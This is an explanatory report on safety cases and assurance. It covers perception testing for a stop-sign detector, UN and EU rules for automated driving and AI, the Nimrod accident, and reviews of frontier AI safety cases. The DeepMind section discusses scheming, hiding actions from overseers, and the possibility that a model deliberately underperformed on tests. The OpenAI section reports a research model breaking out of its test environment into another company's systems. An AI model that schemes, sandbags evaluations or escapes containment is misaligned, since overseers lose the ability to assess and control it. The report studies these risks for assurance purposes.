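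Overlap between boxes in the image is also a poor measure of distance error. Suppose a stop sign 80 metres away appears 9 pixels wide and 9 pixels high, and the detector's box is one pixel too small in both width and height. The overlap is 64/81, or 0.79, which normally counts as a correct detection. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign 90 metres away. That is an error of 10 metres, and the requirement allows only 1.2.

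Hawkins recognizes that the link between overlap and distance needs to be justified, and proposes showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, engineers need to show the reverse, that every box that breaks the limit has too little overlap, but the 9-pixel sign is a counterexample.

Researchers have proposed metrics that take more account of danger. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes into one safety score, and reports that the score revealed dangerous errors that conventional metrics missed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also considers how long detection takes. These scores may be better for comparing models, but in any single score, good results in one area can still offset bad results in another.

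A process measure closes this gap for missed signs. Testers should report missed signs and false detections separately, at the threshold the car will use, and require both results to pass. The distance error needs a design change, because better reporting won't increase the camera's resolution. The car could take the sign's position from the map or measure its distance with another sensor.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means

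The haze test uses a tool from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes each pixel with a uniform haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − haze level) × old pixel + haze level × haze colour

At a haze level of 0.5, half of every pixel's value comes from the haze. To use the result in a safety argument, engineers have to say how much real fog that represents. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of a beam's light gets through. In uniform fog, the haze level for a sign is then roughly 1 − 0.05^(distance/visibility).

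For a sign 80 metres away, the level stays below 0.5 only if visibility is at least about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls within the tested range only once the car is 23 metres from the sign. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared can stop in that distance only from about 26 mph or less. The result therefore doesn't show that the detector copes with dense fog at normal speeds. It also doesn't show that the detector does as well as a competent human driver, the comparison Hawkins wants. Making that comparison would require testing drivers on the same scenes.

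The result also may not be a measurement of this detector. Paterson and colleagues call the plot "illustrative" in their 2025 account of the same example. The DeepCert experiments used models that classify small, cropped pictures of seven speed-limit signs, and did not include a stop-sign detector. Two of those models were called 3A and 3B, and the detector in the BSI example is called "Model 3b". A developer should follow the method but not reuse the reported number.

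The original experiments show why the test is worthwhile. Model 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B on clear pictures (98.8% against 98.4%), but 3B was better at haze levels above about 0.7. Robustness to tiny pixel changes did not predict robustness to haze either. For one picture, two simpler models tolerated the same pixel change, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

The fog gap calls for a design change, such as a visibility sensor that makes the car slow down, or stop driving itself, before the haze exceeds the tested level. Rejecting dark or noisy pictures, as the example does, may not be enough, since a foggy picture can be bright and smooth. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar solution for rain, where a car uses its automatic wipers' sensor to judge when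 the rain is too heavy. Process measures then have to show that the visibility sensor works, and that the detector handles real fog as well as artificial haze.

### Do pictures from German roads suit the UK?

Stop signs themselves may cause little trouble. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) combined American and German stop signs in one class because they look the same. The surroundings differ more, since British drivers keep left, so a model trained in Germany may have learned to expect signs on the right-hand side of the road. Mirroring the pictures to correct for this would also reverse the word "STOP".

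Removing German signs that the UK doesn't use still leaves the data without British signs and objects that the model has never seen and could mistake for a stop sign. Performance can fall sharply on new data. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a model trained on a German benchmark classified 99.9% of that benchmark's signs correctly but only 77.1% of those in another dataset. Differences in how the pictures were taken or cropped may explain part of the drop, but Hawkins's team would face that problem too, because its car's camera differs from the one that took the training pictures.

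The dataset is also small for the range of conditions it has to cover. The data requirements call for pictures of every combination of conditions that can occur, and the list of conditions gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 52,000 pictures in 43 classes, an average of only about 1,200 per class.

The example's dataset matches a public German benchmark in size and number of classes. *Automatic Signboard Recognition in Low Quality Night Images* (2023) reports that this benchmark contains 51,838 cropped pictures. If the example is based on it, there are two further problems. Cropped pictures can teach a model to name a sign but not to find one in a street scene. The benchmark also has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so an average class shows only about 40 different signs. If the team randomly picks 20% of the pictures for testing, most signs in the test set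 will also be in the training data.

Full street scenes are harder to get. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* provides 900, and *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that they contain only 32 stop signs for training.

The team should start with a process measure. It should collect street scenes from British roads, keep all pictures of one sign in the same dataset and test the model on signs it has never seen. If the model fails, the team has to make a design change by retraining it on British pictures. If it passes, the German training data no longer matters much, because the claim rests on how the model performs in Britain.

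### The combined argument

Suppose the safety analysis allows the car to miss 1 stop sign in 1,000. With the gaps closed, the argument about missed signs might read:

1. **Claim:** on mapped British roads and in permitted weather, the car misses at most 1 stop sign in 1,000.
2. **Reasoning:** the car misses a sign only if the camera misses it and the map lacks it. If the camera misses at most 1 sign in 50, and the map lacks at most 1 in 20 of those, the car misses at most 1 in 1,000.
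3. **Smaller claim:** the camera misses at most 1 sign in 50 in every permitted condition.
   - Design: the car uses several frames, and the team trains the model on British pictures.
   - Process: in each condition, independent testers try the camera on 149 new signs without a miss, which supports the claim with 95% confidence.
4. **Smaller claim:** the map contains at least 19 of every 20 signs that the camera misses.
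   - Design: the car stops for a mapped sign even if its camera sees nothing.
   - Process: surveyors collect signs that the camera missed and look for them on the map, and the company updates the map on a fixed schedule.
5. **Smaller claim:** the car drives itself only in permitted conditions.
   - Design: a visibility sensor limits the car's speed, and the car rejects unusable pictures.
   - Process: engineers test the sensor in real fog, and technicians clean and recalibrate it.
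6. **Confidence argument:** the test results are trustworthy because trained labellers marked the signs, developers never saw the verification data, and testers ran the final model on the car's own computer.

Line 4 concerns only the signs that the camera misses, so line 2 doesn't depend on the camera and the map failing independently. The signs the camera misses may be the ones the map is most likely to lack. At roadworks, for example, a temporary stop sign may be dirty, half hidden and too new for the map. If surveyors find many cases like this, the company could require a human to drive through roadworks.

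The safety argument needs separate branches for false signs and misplaced signs, and the map affects both. The map can correct the camera's estimate of a sign's position, but an outdated map may cause the car to stop for a sign that workers removed last week. The team therefore has to set a limit on false stops per 1,000 miles and test the complete car against it, with the map switched on.

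## How regulators and assessors judge the two together

Someone outside the company usually has to decide whether to believe an argument like the one for the stop-sign car. Assessors have less time than the engineers who wrote the argument and see mainly what the company shows them. Regulators therefore tend to ask for evidence about both the product and how the company works, along with reports from the product in use.

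### The UN rules on automated driving

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but Canada, China, Japan and the United States also support the rules.

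The UN's rules for driverless vehicles come in two versions. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

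A driverless car must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer has to support this in three ways, each of which can reveal problems that the others miss:

| Requirement | What the assessor checks | Problem it can reveal | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Whether the company has the people, procedures and records to manage safety over the car's whole life | Engineers release retrained models without repeating the fog tests | The procedures are sound, but the car still misses signs in fog |
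| Safety case and tests | Whether the evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads supports the claims | The detector meets its target in clear weather only | A situation that nobody imagined or simulated |
| Monitoring and reporting in service | What happens to the cars on the road, and how the company responds | Cars ignore a new type of temporary stop sign | Mistakes that leave no trace in the data |

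Mistakes that a car doesn't record may be common. Suppose a car that uses a camera and a map to find stop signs misses 1 sign in 1,000 and meets 50 signs per 1,000 miles. A fleet of these cars that drives 10 million miles a year will miss about 500 signs. In these cases the camera doesn't detect the sign and the map doesn't show it, so nothing prompts the car to record the miss. The company will hear about the few misses that cause a crash or a complaint, but has to send out surveyors to find the rest.

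Assessors also have to decide how far to trust simulations. The manufacturer must show that its virtual tests are credible. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the global version, would require the manufacturer to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. For the stop-sign detector, one limit would be that artificial haze differs from real fog. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would also describe how the car responds to failures, for example with a fallback or a redundant system, so the assessor can compare each design change with its tests.

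### Rules without fixed pass marks

A session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, likewise finds no single performance figure that a car must reach.

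One good reason for this is that manufacturers could tune their cars to pass a fixed list of test scenarios if regulators published one. Another is that no test before release can measure the rate of fatal crashes, which is the outcome that matters most. If careful drivers have one fatal crash in 200 million miles, a car would have to drive about 600 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

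The drawback is that two authorities can reach different decisions about the same car. Suppose one authority compares the car with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, while another compares it with sober, attentive drivers, who have half as many crashes. A car with 30% fewer crashes than the average driver would satisfy the first authority but not the second. The phrase "competent human driver" favours the stricter comparison but doesn't specify a crash rate. Wassyng and colleagues object to judging pacemakers by their documents and would probably object to these rules too.

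Countries that apply the UN Regulation recognize each other's approvals, so differences between their authorities' decisions matter more. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covered countries that simply accept an approval, the British representative replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to apply in the country whose assessors ask the fewest questions.

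Detailed guidance could reduce the differences. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains the requirements with examples and covers safety cases and confirmatory tests. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance may be adopted in March 2027, so the first assessors may have to work without a final version.

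China's representative told UNECE that the country's regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Regulators can use fixed pass marks alongside safety cases. They can easily set a limit for one behaviour, such as how soon a car must brake when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. A car that fails this test is unacceptable regardless of its safety case, but one that passes still needs a safety case because the test covers only one of the many situations it will meet.

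### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also combines the two lines of argument. For high-risk AI systems, Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, while Articles 9 to 15 concern the AI system itself, including risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The division isn't exact, because some of these articles also prescribe activities.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a notified body, an outside organization authorized by a government to assess products, examines AI-based safety components. The body audits the quality management system and reads the technical documentation. It can also request access to the datasets and the model, ask for more evidence, and call for retraining if the results are inadequate.

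The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats the two lines more like alternatives. For safety components that use machine learning, the manufacturer can choose what the notified body examines:

- A sample of the product, after which the manufacturer monitors its own production.
- The manufacturer's quality management system.
- Each individual machine or component.

The choice makes sense for a steel guard, since a factory that reliably follows a good drawing makes good guards. It suits a trained model less well, because every copy is identical and production is easy to control. The hard part is determining whether the original is safe, and audits of the quality system help with that only if they include the model's test results.

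Locherer and colleagues also point out that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing AI-based safety components, and that there may be too few of these bodies. They recommend a safety argument with precise claims, so that an assessor can check each claim and its evidence separately instead of retesting the whole system.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an EU package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

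### An outside review of a frontier AI safety case

Both lines of argument are much younger in frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for these models "nascent". One of the few published examples is Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, DeepMind argues as follows:

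1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need two abilities. It would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and it would need situational awareness, a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities.
3. It therefore lacks at least one of them and cannot cause severe harm in this way.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument by the standards of established safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and some of its own doubts unusually clearly, but they found that much was missing:

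| Missing from the published argument | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| A definition of the system | A test of the model alone may not apply to the same model with tools and long-term memory |
| A description of its use | "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| A definition of severe harm | Without one, nobody can say which events would prove the claim wrong |
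| A risk assessment and a target for reducing the risk | The assessor can't tell how strong the evidence has to be |
| Safety requirements based on a hazard analysis | The assessor can't trace each test to a requirement, or see which requirements have no test |
| Conditions that would end the argument's validity | Developers want to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack, because they make it more useful |

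Barrett and colleagues had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

They also looked for counterexamples to the first step. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, staff had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed, although nobody had hidden anything.

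The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike outage is well above it. The outage was an accident, so it isn't evidence that a scheming model would succeed, but it shows that one bad change can cause severe harm before anyone reacts. This undermines the claim that a model would need exceptional skill at hiding.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's tests moderately good evidence that the model performs poorly on those particular tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that tests of a model's behaviour alone can ever be enough for such a serious decision.

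One of their main objections is that DeepMind relied on product evidence alone. Aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry always combine product tests with evidence about the process and the organization. Useful process evidence here might include a record that the developers never trained the model on the test tasks, proof that employees use the tested version, and the name of someone who must act if a later version does better on the tests.

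The review has limits. It was unclear whether DeepMind used the argument to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research, and Barrett and colleagues applied the stricter standard that suits a deployment decision. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. Bloomfield also helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

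Standards from other industries may also fit AI poorly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways to fail. Developers of AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

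This is a good reason to be lenient about the lack of a complete list of hazards or a precise failure rate, but it doesn't excuse the simpler gaps. Without any advance in research, DeepMind could have stated which tools the model has, who uses it and how much damage counts as severe.

### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI has started to build both design changes and process measures into its own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its early guidelines cover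 technical safeguards as well as operating practices and incident investigation.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company manages risk from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to everyday staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. The company had tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its test environment in July and entered another company's systems.

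The evidence changes as more people get access:

- Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. This step greatly increases the risk, because the model can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and re-examines the warnings that monitoring raised while staff used the model. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

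Like in-service reporting under the UN rules, staff use can reveal problems that the earlier tests missed, but it exposes fewer people. It reveals less about deliberate misuse, since most employees have no reason to attack their own company's systems.

A review before each step is a process measure, and its value depends on who has the authority to stop that step. An internal safety advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the organization that wants to release the model. In November 2026, OpenAI also began to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes. These rules rightly address the assessors' independence, but outsiders will need to see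 whether the assessors publish unwelcome findings and whether any finding delays a release to judge how independent they are in practice.

### Questions for an assessor

Assessors should write their own short list of hazards before they read the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit their thinking. They should begin with the questions that take the least work. Barrett and colleagues found some of the most serious gaps very early. With closer contact, they could have rejected the argument and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

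1. **What is the system, and what is it for?** It is a bad sign if the argument refers to "the model" or "the pump" without giving the version, the attached equipment and the intended users.
2. **What does each piece of evidence support?** Some developers supply 300 test reports and no claims. An assessor can pick a report and ask which claim would fail without it. If nobody can answer, the report isn't part of the argument.
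3. **Could this process affect this hazard?** Code review can't stop a battery from ageing, and unit tests can't stop a nurse from typing 50 instead of 5.0. A process can be excellent and still have nothing to do with the hazard beside it in the table.
4. **Who checked that the design change works?** Drawings and suppliers' data sheets show what a part should do. The assessor should look for a test of the finished product under the worst conditions it will meet, such as the thickest tube that the hospital uses.
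5. **Do the records describe the same product?** Trouble is likely if the company reviewed version 2.1, tested version 2.2 and sells version 2.3.
6. **Is the evidence strong enough for the number?** A claim of 1 failure in a million demands needs more than 3,000 successful trials. If the developer relies on a strict process to make up the difference, the argument should say so and give reasons.
7. **Was the reviewer independent?** Reviewers are not independent if they helped with the design, report to the project's manager or lose money when the project is late. An outside reviewer who saw only a summary isn't much better. It helps to ask for an example of a review that changed the product.
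8. **What is still open?** An argument isn't complete if it contains hazards marked "further work required", unless a named person has accepted each remaining risk and explained why.
9. **What would change the conclusion?** The developer should be able to name a result from service that would reopen the argument, and the person who would have to act on it.

Suppose the manufacturer of the infusion pump sends an assessor this entry:

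> Hazard 12, an overdose from a mistyped rate, is controlled. The evidence is that development followed the medical software standard, all 400 unit tests passed, and an independent review was completed on 3 March.

The entry doesn't show that the hazard is under control, even if everything in it is true. "Controlled" is imprecise because it gives no acceptable rate of overdoses. The software can meet the standard, pass the tests and still deliver a wrong rate that a nurse typed. The entry also omits who reviewed the pump and what they looked at. A useful replacement would claim that the pump rejects any rate above the drug's limit, cite a test of that limit on the version for sale, and report how often nurses in a realistic trial entered wrong rates below the limit.

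The assessor's response should depend on the type of gap. If the evidence exists but the claim is missing, the developer only needs to write the claim. If a design change is untested, the developer needs to test it. But if the developer has cited a process that can't affect the hazard, better records won't help, and the product or the way people use it probably has to change.

### The Nimrod safety case

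On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger had built up through three design decisions. The original design included the duct. In 1979, engineers added a cooling unit that ran on hot air from the engines, which kept part of the ducting hot for long periods in flight. In 1989, they made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature, which created another way for fuel to escape near the duct.

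The Nimrod had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave considered the best chance to find this danger before the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. On paper, the work included a list of hazards, inspections of the aircraft, progress meetings and an outside check. Haddon-Cave found that each of these had failed:

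- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At the handover meetings, it gave the impression that the work was complete.
- The project team later graded the duct hazard as "tolerable" without an adequate basis.
- QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports.
- In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety did not treat this as a reason to look again at the ducts.

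The aircraft's 30 years of flying could prove little about its safety, though many of those involved assumed from that record that it was "safe anyway". Suppose the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire, 150,000 of them since the refuelling change of 1989. Only the later hours count, because the earlier ones were flown with a different design. Under the formula for failure-free trials, those 150,000 hours support a claim of fewer than 1 fire in 50,000 hours, with 95% confidence. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year could still lose an aircraft every five years.

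An auditor who checked only whether each step had taken place could have approved the Nimrod's safety case. Asking the seventh and eighth questions, which require no knowledge of fuel systems, would have exposed its faults. For the eighth, the auditor would have counted the open hazards and quickly seen that the work was unfinished. For the seventh, the auditor would have found that the independent adviser had not read the reports.

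Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's. He thought they had become too long, that companies too often wrote them without the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and that audits looked at procedure instead of substance. Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Assuming from the start that the Nimrod was safe made this bias worse.

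Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how people carried out the work, not in the method. The facts give this reply considerable support. People using the method had put the duct on the list of hazards but then failed to assess it. The older approval system did no better, since it let through the design changes of 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the organization that operates the aircraft write them.

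But the reply doesn't fully answer Leveson. If a method works only when a busy manager reads hundreds of pages sceptically, some failures are predictable and can reasonably be counted against the method. Haddon-Cave's changes would help, because a manager is more likely to notice an open fire hazard in a 20-page document. Leveson's objection calls for a different remedy, a reviewer whose job is to show that the aircraft is unsafe and who has the authority to ground it.
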